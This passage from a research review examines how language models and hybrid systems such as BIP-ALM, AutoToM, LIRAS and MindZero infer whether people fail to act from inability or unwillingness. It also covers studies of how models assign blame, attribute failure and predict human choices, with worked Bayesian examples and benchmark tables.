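A closed restaurant and a small town with no Thai food both limit opportunity, whereas Ruth's neighbour also has to consider how far Ruth can reach. Alice's illness is less clear, because it might make her unable to keep a curry down or just make her not want one that day.

Obstacles of this kind are easier for an observer because they are part of the scene. At every step, the models had information about which restaurants Bob could see and whether they were open, so they only had to infer his tastes. A lack of skill is usually hidden, so the observer has to infer it along with the preference. LAIP could do this in principle if each hypothesis combined a taste with an ability, though Gelpí and colleagues didn't try it. Twenty tastes and two levels of ability would make 40 hypotheses, each with its own set of predictions for every move.

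Other story tests come close to the problem without isolating it. *CogToM* (2026), a collection of 46 theory-of-mind tasks, includes stories in which people act against their stated desires and the model has to explain why. In such a story, Ruth might say she loves honey and then leave it on the shelf. Stating the desire removes one of the two unknowns. *CogToM* also tests whether a model understands what someone was trying to do when an action fails, but a visible attempt shows that the person was willing.

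An older example is closer to the experiments in which a human failed to hand food to chimpanzees. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), researchers gave LaMDA, an early Google language model, written versions of experiments from developmental psychology. LaMDA often offered to help people in the stories, sometimes even when they had dropped something on purpose. Children are less inclined to help in that case, because the person doesn't need it.

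### Blaming those who could have helped

People also separate "can't" from "won't" when they assign blame, as the toddlers did when they judged the puppets that refused to help. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 language models with a collection of 7,639 questions about how much responsibility or blame someone deserves for a bad outcome. The questions are based on stories, some from classic psychology research and others from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.

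In one story, a general lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to shell. The platoon leader and the soldier under him know that workers are cleaning one of the buildings, but the general doesn't. The platoon leader orders a strike on that building anyway, and it injures the workers. The models rate the blame each of the three men deserves as high, medium, low or none, and then rate his responsibility on the same scale. Yu and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches the rating of two psychologists, and they dropped the questions on which the psychologists disagreed.

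Each character also has labels for five factors, including voluntariness and controllability. Voluntariness is whether the character acted freely, without orders or pressure. Controllability is whether he had the means, skills and opportunity to prevent the outcome. The soldier might have been physically able to hold fire but not free to do so, and these two labels can record that.

Grok-4.3 had the highest overall agreement with the psychologists, at 58%. Most models agreed with them less often about characters who couldn't have prevented the outcome. GPT-5-mini's ratings of blame matched the psychologists' 55% of the time for characters who had control and 37% for those who didn't. The figures for Grok-4.3 were 61% and 58%, while Step-3.7-flash showed the opposite pattern, at 55% and 62%. Lower agreement could mean that a model blames characters without control too much or excuses them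 too readily, and these figures don't show which. Yu and colleagues point out that the two groups of stories also differ in other ways. And because controllability combines skill with means and opportunity, even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model takes skill into account.

Reminding the models of the five factors hardly helped. Average accuracy was 40.5% when the models answered directly, 41.9% when the prompt asked them to consider each factor, and 43.1% when it just asked them to reason step by step. LAIP's steps helped GPT-4o far more with Bob's lunch, but unlike the list of factors, they gave it a procedure to follow.

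Yu and colleagues also studied the internal activity of five small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each factor, they trained a simple classifier to find a direction in the activity that tracked the factor, then pushed the activity along that direction just before the model gave its rating. If a model uses a factor as people do, increasing that factor should increase blame. The push had this effect for intention and obligation in all five models. It had this effect least often for controllability, and then only at scattered points in the network.

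This is weak evidence that these small models make little use of whether a person could have prevented the harm. Yu and colleagues counted a push as successful only if more than half of the ratings moved as predicted, so a real but smaller influence would not have counted. The leading models may also work differently.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*. They asked 12 models, some of them with and without extended reasoning, about two patients who need the same kidney. One patient has harmed his health, for example by drinking or smoking. In some versions he didn't know the risks but could easily have found out. Others differ only in that he had no way of finding out.

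All the models responded more strongly than people did to whether the patient had access to the information, and they held an uninformed patient much less responsible. So language models can excuse someone who couldn't have known. However, the obstacle is again a lack of opportunity, which is explicit in the story.

The same study includes a harder case, in which some patients kept drinking after their diagnosis while others stopped. Hosseini and colleagues don't specify whether those who continued were unable to stop or didn't want to, although addiction makes this an obvious question. Models and people gave almost identical ratings of responsibility for the harmful behaviour, 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. These ratings match for such patients in general, but they could still differ for a patient who had tried to quit ten times.

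The models mostly didn't act on these judgements. Most people gave the kidney to the patient who hadn't harmed his own health, while the models tended to choose at random. The models behaved differently with money in *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which compares requests for financial help that open and close the same way but differ in how the person came to need it. In one set, somebody can't pay the rent because an employer laid them off after months of weak sales, because they quit in the hope of finding something better, or because they lost their job after drinking made them miss shifts. Another version adds that the drinker is now 30 days sober.

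The 14 models favoured people whose troubles had an outside cause over people who had caused their own. The cause of the need mattered several times, and sometimes about ten times, as much as the person's race or gender. The models let fault affect a rent payment but not a transplant, and it isn't obvious why. One possible reason is that money can be divided, so a model can favour one person without leaving the other with nothing. Another is that medical ethics has well-known arguments against punishing patients for their habits, which the models' training data will have included.

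Lukk's requests are well matched, and the difference between "laid off" and "quit" is close to the difference between "couldn't" and "wouldn't". But the model can read in each request whether the person was laid off or quit. A model that had learned only that people feel sorry for those who were laid off would give the same answers as one that worked out who had a choice.

### A test of skill against will

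We found no matched test of skill against will in work from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist. Such a test would need two stories with the same choice and opportunity that differ only in the person's skill. The story of Ruth's breakfast can be adapted for this.

Ruth is alone in the kitchen. A full jar of honey stands beside her plate, and its child-proof cap opens only if she presses down while turning it. She eats her toast with butter and leaves the honey. In the first version, she opens caps like this every day at the pharmacy where she works. In the second, she has never managed to open one. The third version is a control. She has never managed to open a child-proof cap in this version either, but the honey has an ordinary lid and the child-proof cap is on a bottle of cleaning fluid.

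The model has to estimate the probability that Ruth would have enjoyed some honey. With the figures used for the locked door, the answers are about 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10. With other priors, the second answer should still be the highest and the first and third about equal. A model that treats every omission as a sign of dislike would give three low answers. A model that reacts to the mention of a difficult cap would give similar answers to the second and third.

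A fourth version should end before Ruth eats anything, to test whether a model answers that people want something just because they can't have it. As with the locked door, the answer should be the same as for the second version.

The item can also test whether a model's predictions and explanations agree. After somebody moves the honey to a jar with an ordinary lid, the model has to predict what Ruth will have tomorrow. If its explanation was that she probably disliked honey, it should predict butter. The story could also test blame by having a guest ask for the honey and Ruth leave the jar closed. A guest who knows that she opens such caps all day has some reason to be annoyed.

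## Language models combined with planning algorithms

LAIP uses a language model to predict what Bob would do under each hypothesis, then infers his tastes with ordinary arithmetic. BIP-ALM also takes the probabilities of actions from a language model, but its designers chose in advance which mental states to consider. In AutoToM, the language model also chooses the mental states. In LIRAS, the language model writes a small program that describes a person and their surroundings, and a planning algorithm makes all the predictions. Of these systems, only LIRAS estimates how much effort an action takes.

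### BIP-ALM and the search for a cupcake

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced BIP-ALM and a benchmark of 600 questions about people looking for things at home. In 134 simulated videos, a person searches a flat for an everyday object, and a text describes what is in the rooms and what the person does. Half the questions ask what the person believes, and half ask what they are looking for. Each question has two possible answers, one clearly more probable than the other. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, and the text mentions a cupcake in the microwave, where she may be heading. She is probably looking for the cupcake, because she could have picked up the glass but didn't.

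BIP-ALM answers such a question in four steps:

1. GPT-4 converts the text into short statements, such as that the apple is in the fridge. A vision system does the same for the video, and a program merges the two sets.
2. GPT-4 turns the two possible answers into hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a belief.
3. A small language model estimates how probable each of the person's actions would be under each hypothesis.
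4. The program multiplies these probabilities together and picks the hypothesis with the larger product.

Leaving aside a term for how the person's beliefs change, the comparison is

P(H₁ | actions) / P(H₂ | actions) = Π P(aₜ | H₁) / P(aₜ | H₂)

where aₜ is the action at step t and both hypotheses start out equally probable.

Errors come mainly from the estimated probabilities. In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it without taking anything. BIP-ALM has to decide whether she wants a plate or a salmon. It correctly chooses the salmon, but rates it only 1.32 times as likely as the plate, which makes the salmon 57% probable. Someone who wants a plate and finds one will nearly always take it, so closing the oven should have been much stronger evidence against the plate. Opening the oven had also raised the language model's estimate that Karen wanted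 the plate, because there was a plate inside. The benchmark records only which answer was rated more likely, so a correct answer gets full credit even when the inference behind it is weak.

The table shows how often people and models identified the goal from the text alone. The last column covers questions in which someone opens a container and closes it without taking anything, as Karen did. The LAIP score comes from Gelpí and colleagues.

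| Percentage of goal questions answered correctly | All | Container closed again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| LAIP | 67.5 | – |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J | 61.7 | 30.7 |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| BIP-ALM with GPT-J, before fine-tuning | 46.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4 | 34.0 | 2.7 |

People do better when they can also watch the video (88.5%), since the text leaves out some of what they need. Guessing would give 50%, so GPT-4's 2.7% reflects a consistent mistake. Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed people want something from whichever container they open, which would mean it treated declining an object as a sign of wanting it.

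BIP-ALM's fourth step didn't help with goals until the researchers fine-tuned the language model on 1,000 simulated videos labelled with each person's true goal and beliefs. Before that, BIP-ALM did no better than guessing. Jin and colleagues note that even the untuned version beat the much larger GPT-4, but GPT-4 did poorly on goals. BIP-ALM's training on simulated people carried over to real ones. When three volunteers steered the simulated person through two unfamiliar flats, BIP-ALM answered 68% or 75% of the goal questions correctly from video and text, depending on its language model. GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, got 45%.

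None of the 600 questions in *MMToM-QA* is about cost or ability, and Jin and colleagues leave "constraints" to a future version. The people in the videos can always take what they find. In at least half of the goal questions, the wrong answer is an object the person has seen and not taken, and the right answer is one they haven't seen yet. A system that treated every failure to take something as a lack of interest would answer all of these correctly, but it would also conclude that Ruth dislikes honey. *MMToM-QA* therefore contains only the easier case of a matched pair, the one in which the person could have chosen otherwise.

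Later work with the same benchmark has the same gap. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses a small trained model to guide language models with up to 405 billion parameters through the Bayesian calculation, and finds that larger models do better. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) adds a second person. Its 900 questions are about what people believe, what they intend towards each other, and what they think the other wants. None of them is about whether someone who fails to help was able to, or how much trouble helping would have been. Its method, LIMP, describes everything in ordinary language, whereas BIP-ALM needs hand-designed symbols. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, notes that researchers have tested BIP-ALM and LIMP only on multiple-choice questions. Those questions supply the possible answers, whereas Ruth's neighbour has to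 think of the possible explanations himself.

### AutoToM chooses what to consider

AutoToM, from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, doesn't need a fixed list of mental states for each task. A language model reads the story and proposes the few hidden variables that seem necessary to answer the question, such as what a character saw or wants. It suggests possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link them. A program then applies Bayes' rule and scores the result:

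U = −H − α × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of its uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally probable. The weight α is 0.02, so each additional variable lowers the score slightly. If the score doesn't exceed −0.693, AutoToM tries adding another variable or an earlier moment in the story.

In one story, Kavya the florist sees fresh roses. A monkey then nibbles them, and she starts arranging the bouquet. AutoToM estimates the probability that she thinks the roses are still fresh. Its first model includes only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believes. It gives a probability of 0.50 and a score of −0.693 − 0.04 = −0.733, which is too low. Adding her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet raises the probability to 0.97 and the score to −0.195.

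This score works well when a question has a definite answer, but it would work badly for Ruth's honey. With the probabilities from the neighbour's calculation, a model that includes only whether she wants honey, and assumes she can reach it, puts the probability of wanting at 0.10, with an entropy of 0.31 and a score of −0.33. A model that also includes whether she can reach it puts the probability of wanting at 0.36, with an entropy of 0.65 and a score of −0.69. The first model scores higher because ignoring inability makes the answer more certain.

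AutoToM wouldn't make this comparison, because the variables it can add are goals, beliefs, observations and beliefs about other people's minds, not cost or ability. It could infer that Ruth thinks the jar is empty, but not that she can't lift it down. The shelf's height might still affect the language model's estimate of how likely Ruth is to leave honey she wants, but that would help only if the story already included how far she could reach.

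Tests of beliefs and goals don't reveal this weakness. With GPT-4o as its language model, AutoToM averaged 80.9% on five benchmarks, while GPT-4o alone averaged 63.4%. On *MMToM-QA*'s goal questions, AutoToM scored 62.3% and GPT-4o 32.3%. On *MuMA-ToM*, AutoToM scored 81.4% and LIMP 76.6%. When Zhang, Jin and colleagues specified the variables for each benchmark by hand instead of letting AutoToM choose them, the average rose only to 82.7%. They report that AutoToM sometimes misses a relevant variable, and that the language model's probabilities become unreliable when several hypotheses are similar.

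### LIRAS writes a program and a planner inverts it

LIRAS, the system built by Ying and colleagues, receives written instructions, a question and a series of pictures of an agent moving across a grid. A language model that accepts images, Gemini 2.0 Flash, writes a program for the setting that lists the kinds of object, the possible actions and the conditions under which each action works. It also writes a description of the agent's possible goals, beliefs, rewards and costs, and reads the pictures square by square to locate everything. A planning algorithm then produces the final answer without the language model.

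The planner assumes that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected utility:

P(action | goal, beliefs, rewards, costs) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the reward for reaching the goal minus the lowest cost of reaching it by a route that begins with this action. If the agent doesn't know which objects are where, Q is an average over the situations the agent considers possible. This is HBToM's noisy rationality rule with rewards added.

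To work backwards, the program lists every combination of goal g, beliefs b, rewards r and costs c. It gives each one a weight and updates the weight after every step the agent takes:

P(g, b, r, c | actions) ∝ P(g | r, c) × Π P(aₜ | g, bₜ, r, c)

The first term on the right is the probability that an agent with these rewards and costs would choose this goal, which again depends on reward minus cost. The product is over the agent's steps. All combinations of rewards and costs start out equally probable. To estimate how hard some ground is to cross, LIRAS averages the cost over all the combinations, using their final weights.

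The result is a joint posterior, so effort and reward stay linked, as wanting and reach did for Ruth's neighbour. A long walk to an object raises the estimate of its value only in the combinations of effort and reward where the walk is hard.

### One astronaut, two unknowns

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' astronaut task tests this. An astronaut crosses an alien planet towards a space station and may pick up care packages on the way. People judge from the path how tiring each kind of ground is and how much the astronaut wants each package. The task has 47 pictures, each with a different path or layout.

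An example with invented numbers shows how an astronaut's path can reveal both her abilities and her desires. Suppose a package lies off the direct route, behind a strip of purple ground. Fetching it takes 5 extra units of effort if she walks round the strip. Crossing the strip takes 2 extra units if purple ground is easy for her and 12 if it is hard. The package is worth either 8 or 1 to her. An observer gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25, sets β to 1 and, to simplify the arithmetic, treats each route as a single choice.

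If the astronaut wants the package and the ground is hard, the utility is 0 for going straight to the station, 8 − 5 = 3 for walking round and 8 − 12 = −4 for crossing. She walks round with probability 0.95. If she wants the package and the ground is easy, crossing has a utility of 6, so she walks round with probability 0.05. If she doesn't much want the package, she walks round with probability 0.02 on hard ground and 0.01 on easy ground.

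She walks round. The probability that she wants the package is (0.95 + 0.05) / 1.03, or 0.97, and the probability that purple ground is hard is (0.95 + 0.02) / 1.03, or 0.94. The other routes lead to different conclusions:

| What the astronaut does | She wants the package | Purple ground is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Walks round the strip to the package | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Crosses the strip to the package | 0.78 | below 0.01 |
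| Goes straight to the station | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Goes straight to the station, with no way round the strip | 0.36 | 0.73 |

The last two rows differ only in whether she had another way to reach the package. If she ignores the package when a detour is available, she almost certainly doesn't want it, but if the only way is across the purple ground, she might want it and be unable to face the crossing. The detour helps the observer in the same way as moving Ruth's honey to the counter.

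The task leaves out one part of the neighbour's problem. Each picture shows only one astronaut, so a high cost could mean that the ground is steep or that she is a poor climber. An observer would need to see several astronauts on the same ground to tell which. LIRAS also treats complete barriers differently from hard ground. It can infer how tiring the ground is, but barriers are part of the program it writes for the setting, so the input must describe or show them.

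### How closely LIRAS matches people

Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's answers with people's in the astronaut task and two other settings. In the food truck task, a student who cannot see every truck walks across campus looking for lunch, and people judge what the student believes and likes. In the gem task, a player collects keys to open the doors of a maze, and people judge which gem the player is after. The researchers varied the rules for the keys and added a version with two players.

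The table gives the correlations with people's average judgements. The version without the planner writes the same programs as LIRAS, but Gemini 2.0 Flash then answers the question itself.

| What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without the planner | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.01 | −0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
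| Astronaut: rewards | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.11 | −0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut: costs | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.80 |
| Gems: one key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Gems: two keys per door | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Gems: reusable keys | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

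In the gem tasks, the judgments of one half of the human participants correlated with those of the other half at 0.73 to 0.80, so LIRAS agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

OpenAI's o3, the only reasoning model in the comparison, did slightly better than LIRAS on the astronaut's costs, though the difference is within the margin of error, and far worse on rewards. One possible reason is that people's cost judgements are easier to imitate with a simple rule, such as that ground the astronaut avoids is hard and ground she crosses is easy. To judge how much she wants a package, an observer must also consider the effort she spent on it, or would have had to spend. Ying and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, o3 could recognise that something was difficult without taking the difficulty into account when judging what someone wanted.

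The reusable keys provide another matched pair, in which people and models saw the same movements under two sets of rules. In one maze, the player heads right, away from a nearby blue key on the left. If each key works only once, people conclude that the player is after gem B, since a player after another gem would have had reason to fetch the nearer key. If keys are reusable, a single key on the right opens both doors on the way to gem A, and people rate A and B about equally. LIRAS's ratings changed in the same way, while the other models still favoured B. The two versions differ in the player's opportunity, because the rules determine what the player can reach with a given key.

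Most of LIRAS's errors come from its language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which sometimes invented details or wrote faulty code. LIRAS therefore generated new programs until one ran to the end, but a program can run and still describe the wrong rules. Ying and colleagues also had to state the grid size and the available actions in the instructions. Rules that a person would assume, such as not walking through buildings, have to be explicit too.

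### MindZero learns without being told the answer

AutoToM makes about 30 calls to a language model per question, which is too slow for an assistant working alongside somebody. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, train a small language model to reach the same kind of conclusion in one step. The model observes a person's actions and proposes several hypotheses about what the person wants or believes, each with a probability q. Nobody tells it which one is correct. Instead, it receives a reward for hypotheses that explain the actions:

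reward = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum is high when the hypotheses mᵢ have high prior probability and make the actions likely. The second part is the entropy of the model's answer, which rewards spreading probability over several hypotheses. For a given list of hypotheses, the reward is highest when each q is proportional to likelihood times prior, as in Bayes' rule. ToMnet's training had a similar effect, but ToMnet only had to predict actions, while MindZero has to state what the person wants.

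Suppose such a model listed two explanations for Ruth's breakfast: she wants the honey but can't reach it, or she can reach it but doesn't want it. In the neighbour's calculation, likelihood times prior is 0.2375 for both. The model's reward is −0.74 if it gives each explanation a probability of 0.5, and −1.44 if it puts all the probability on one. Without the entropy term, the reward would be −1.44 however the probability was divided, so the model would not be rewarded for staying undecided. AutoToM's score subtracts entropy, so it has the opposite effect. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, removing the entropy term reduced the model's usefulness as an assistant the most.

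Without the prior, a model could explain almost any action by proposing that the person wants every object in the flat. In the household tasks, a large language model rates how plausible each goal is, and gives a low rating to one such as putting an apple in the dishwasher. The same language model also estimates the likelihoods in these tasks, while a planner estimates them in a simpler grid world. MindZero therefore learns any mistakes that the language model or the planner makes about how people act.

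MindZero's hypotheses don't include costs or abilities. For household assistance, its instructions list five possible tasks, such as setting the table or putting things in the fridge. In the grid world, it guesses which two coloured blocks somebody wants to put together. It could learn to stay undecided between inability and unwillingness only if researchers first gave it a way to express inability.

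The small models became much more accurate on *MMToM-QA*. The table gives accuracy across all questions, which cover both beliefs and goals. The GPT-4o scores are from 2025 and the rest are from 2026.

| Language model | Alone | With AutoToM | Trained with MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.0% | 75.5% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 76.5% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2% | 80.2% | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.8% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
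| Llama 3.1-8B | 41.3% | 54.0% | 76.2% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 34.8% | 51.0% | 77.8% |

Newer language models benefit less from AutoToM, which added 31 points to GPT-4o's score but only 11 or 12 to GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 reached 73.5% without AutoToM when it reasoned before answering. But on questions about the grid world, AutoToM lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score from 68% to 47%, though AutoToM had to work from a written transcript of the scene.

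The rise from 34.8% to 77.8% may be partly due to a shortcut. For the training questions about goals, Zhang, Lu and colleagues paired an object that the person had seen with one that the person hadn't. A model could learn to always choose the unseen object, which is also the right answer to many of the benchmark's goal questions. The published scores aren't broken down by question type, so we can't tell how much the shortcut contributed.

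### What the designers supplied

The hybrids may do better than language models because their designers did much of the reasoning in advance, by building in the assumption that people act rationally and supplying the list of explanations to consider.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every observer needs a rationality assumption, so supplying one isn't cheating in itself. But writing down an agent's possible goals and costs as well isn't enough. The version of LIRAS without the planner had all of these in its program and still did little better than Gemini 2.0 Flash alone on the astronaut task. The improvement came from the planner's calculation, at least for a language model of that strength. Ying and colleagues didn't give the programs to o3, which might have made better use of them.

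However, the assumption affects what the system concludes. LIRAS's instructions set how rational the agent is in advance, whereas HBToM estimates this from the agent's behaviour. In the astronaut example, suppose one astronaut in five picks a route at random. If she walks round the purple strip, the probability that the ground is hard to cross is then 83% instead of 94%, and the probability that she wants the package is 85% instead of 97%. A planner that ignores random choices will mistake some bad navigators for people on difficult ground. The tests also favoured LIRAS, because hand-built models of rational agents already matched people's answers on the food truck and astronaut tasks.

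The list of explanations each model considers is a bigger problem. BIP-ALM takes its hypotheses from the answer options, and neither AutoToM nor MindZero includes cost. LIRAS does, but its instructions to the language model contain a worked example of inferring a person's beliefs and goals and the cost of crossing black and white ground. The instructions also describe someone heading home who might stop for a flower or a pizza, much as the astronaut might stop for a package. The other models received the same description of the astronaut task as LIRAS, but not this template. The template may account for some of LIRAS's lead, although o3 inferred costs just as well without it.

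The astronaut question also asks directly how hard the ground is to cross, so the language model doesn't have to identify effort as a possible explanation. But if somebody asks Ruth's neighbour whether she likes honey, he has to notice for himself that the height of the shelf matters. A fair test would remove effort from LIRAS's worked example, describe Ruth's breakfast and ask only what she likes. If the language model then wrote a program that included the effort of reaching the shelf, it would have identified the explanation itself. None of these studies includes such a test.

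## What language models read into people's failures and mistakes

LIRAS and the other hybrids infer why someone passed up a package or a cupcake. People also fail at tasks or make choices that do them no good, and observers can misread the reasons for both. A teacher may think a student failed an exam out of laziness when the material was too hard for him. A shopkeeper may think a customer bought a product because she likes it when she actually misread the price.

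### Four causes of failure

Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain events and behaviour. Fritz Heider, who introduced it in 1958, distinguished causes in the person (internal) from causes in the situation (external). Bernard Weiner later applied the theory to success and failure and named four common causes. Yu and colleagues explain that he also classified causes by stability (whether they last) and controllability (whether the person could have acted otherwise).

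| Cause of failure | Internal or external | Does it last? | Can the person control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ability | Internal | Yes | No |
| Low effort | Internal | No | Yes |
| Hard task | External | Yes | No |
| Bad luck | External | No | No |

Low ability is a form of inability, and low effort is usually closer to unwillingness. Both are causes within the person, so a test that only measures whether a model attributes failure to the person or the situation cannot distinguish them.

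### Why did Amina fail?

Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave language models short reports of success and failure, such as that Amina failed her programming class. The model had to choose among Weiner's four causes. GPT-4o wrote 400 templates covering ten areas of life, including education, work and healthcare. The researchers filled these in with names typical of men or women and stated the person's race, religion or nationality, for a total of about 140,000 prompts. They tested Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, and scored each answer by the probabilities the model gave the four options:

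d = (P(effort) + P(ability)) − (P(difficulty) + P(luck))

A positive score, d, for a failure means that the model attributes it mostly to the person. If a model assigns 0.6 to low effort, 0.1 to low ability and a total of 0.3 to the external causes, d is 0.4. Swapping the effort and ability figures does not change d, although the first answer suggests that Amina should study harder and the second that she needs help. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that separating effort from ability could reveal further stereotypes.

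The prompts don't contain enough information to determine why Amina failed. All four causes make failure likely, so knowing that she failed does little to distinguish them, and the model's answer mostly reflects its prior. The test therefore can't show whether a model explains failures correctly, but it can show bias. If changing only Amina's nationality makes the model attribute the failure more to her, it is applying a different prior based on nationality.

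### How the answers shifted

The models started with different priors. Aya-Expanse-8B mostly chose task difficulty and luck as explanations, while the two larger models chose effort most often. Within the Llama family, the 1-billion-parameter version tended to attribute failure to circumstances, and the 70-billion-parameter version tended to attribute it to the person. A larger model may therefore be more likely to attribute Amina's failure to her, even if it has no more information about her.

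The answers also varied by gender and group, but without a consistent pattern. Models gave more internal explanations for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men of the same groups, and mostly external ones for White and Black men. The models often blamed Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people for their own failures. Raj and colleagues conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, which fits some of these results better than others.

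The statistical tests are also weaker evidence of bias than they appear. After a correction for the large number of tests, 78% to 89% of the single-person results were significant. But each test compared one group's score with zero, so a significant result means that a model leaned towards internal or external causes for that group, not that it treated two groups differently. If every group scored 0.4, every result could be significant without any bias between groups.

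Small changes in wording also add noise. When the researchers changed "X, a [nationality]" to "X, who is [nationality]", Llama-3.3-70B gave the same answer in 80% to 99% of cases, depending on the nationality and the area of life. The lowest figure was for African people in sports. A small gap between groups could therefore come from the phrasing.

Other prompts described two people who had both succeeded or both failed at the same task. All three models blamed a person more for failing when someone else had failed too, even though a second failure suggests that the task was hard and the person is less to blame. Suppose 30% of exams are hard, and a student fails a hard exam with probability 0.8 and an ordinary one with probability 0.2. The probability that the exam was hard is 0.63 after one student fails and 0.87 after a second student fails independently. However, the paper's appendix describes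 Llama-3.3-70B's answers about pairs as relying on difficulty and luck, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

### Students, workers and patients

People are a biased standard for judging these models. *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which teachers expected less of poorer and ethnic minority students even when their academic performance was equal. A model that imitated teachers perfectly would share this bias. When models compared two people in Raj and colleagues' workplace prompts, they consistently favoured people of other religions over Buddhists and Sikhs.

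Hosseini and colleagues also used stories about patients, varying the habit that had damaged their kidneys. Both models and people gave similar ratings of responsibility whether the patient drank heavily, took drugs, smoked or ate badly. An observer who thought addiction made a habit harder to stop might have rated these patients differently. Turning on extended reasoning raised the ratings of the same stories in five of the seven model families that allowed the comparison.

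More information about the person and the situation may help. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) added a user's goal and the context of the message to prompts about social media posts. Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma then classified the posts more accurately and with less attribution bias. A prompt about Amina could similarly include how much she studied and how many of her classmates passed.

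### Predicting which gamble people take

The opposite error is to assume that a person who chose badly got what they wanted. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models expect people to choose well, using 9,831 problems from a large dataset of human choices between gambles. In a typical problem, someone might choose between $5 for certain and a 60% chance of $10. The second option has the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability), at 0.6 × $10 = $6.

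The researchers asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, what a person would choose. The table compares their predictions with people's actual choices and with a rule that always picks the higher expected value.

| Language model | People's choices, zero-shot | People's choices, chain of thought | Expected value, zero-shot | Expected value, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
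| Llama 3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | – | 0.58 | – | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the rule of choosing the option with the higher expected value. The published error figures imply that GPT-4o, when reasoning step by step, predicted that option in about 97% of problems, while most people chose it in about 74%. Always predicting the option with the higher expected value would have predicted people's choices about as well as GPT-4o did.

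Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions did not closely match people's choices or the rule. GPT-4 Turbo's answers looked like a mixture of weighing the probabilities sensibly and ignoring them. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had chosen.

"Rational" here means maximising expected value, and departing from that isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who takes the certain $5 may have miscalculated or dislike risk. The study shows that the models mispredicted people's choices, but it can't show how many of those choices were errors.

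People might make the same prediction errors. Liu and colleagues had no human forecasts to compare with the models', but they cite earlier work in which people underestimated how much risk influenced others.

### Reading preferences from choices

The same study also tested the reverse inference, using 47 choices from an earlier psychology experiment. In each, a person picks a set of sweets that includes a particular sweet, X, over other sets. Observers rank the choices by how strongly each suggests that the person likes X. Choosing X over two other sweets is stronger evidence than choosing it over one. In another version, the items are electric shocks, and choosing one shock over two is little evidence that the person likes it.

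GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation with people's of 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks with chain-of-thought prompts, and 0.65 and 0.51 without them. The models resembled people more closely when interpreting others' choices than when predicting them. Liu and colleagues attribute this to people also interpreting others as if they chose rationally. For sweets, the best rational models had a correlation of 0.98 with people's rankings.

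However, a model's interpretation can match people's and still be wrong. If people and models both assume that others choose sensibly, they will misread the same mistakes. The 47 choices don't test for this, because each makes sense for someone with the right tastes.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the language models use the same picture of human choice to predict people's choices and to interpret them. Their evidence is indirect because they compared the predictions and the interpretations with a rational model, not with each other. Muchovej and colleagues made the direct comparison for GPT-4o in their two worlds and found much less consistency.

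### What newer models do

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of these two tasks on newer models. The closest test of predictions about people is a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100. Whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, often two thirds, wins. If the others pick at random, the average is about 50 and the best answer is about 33. If everybody works that out, the best answer is 22, and so on down to 0. Most people stop after one or two steps of this reasoning.

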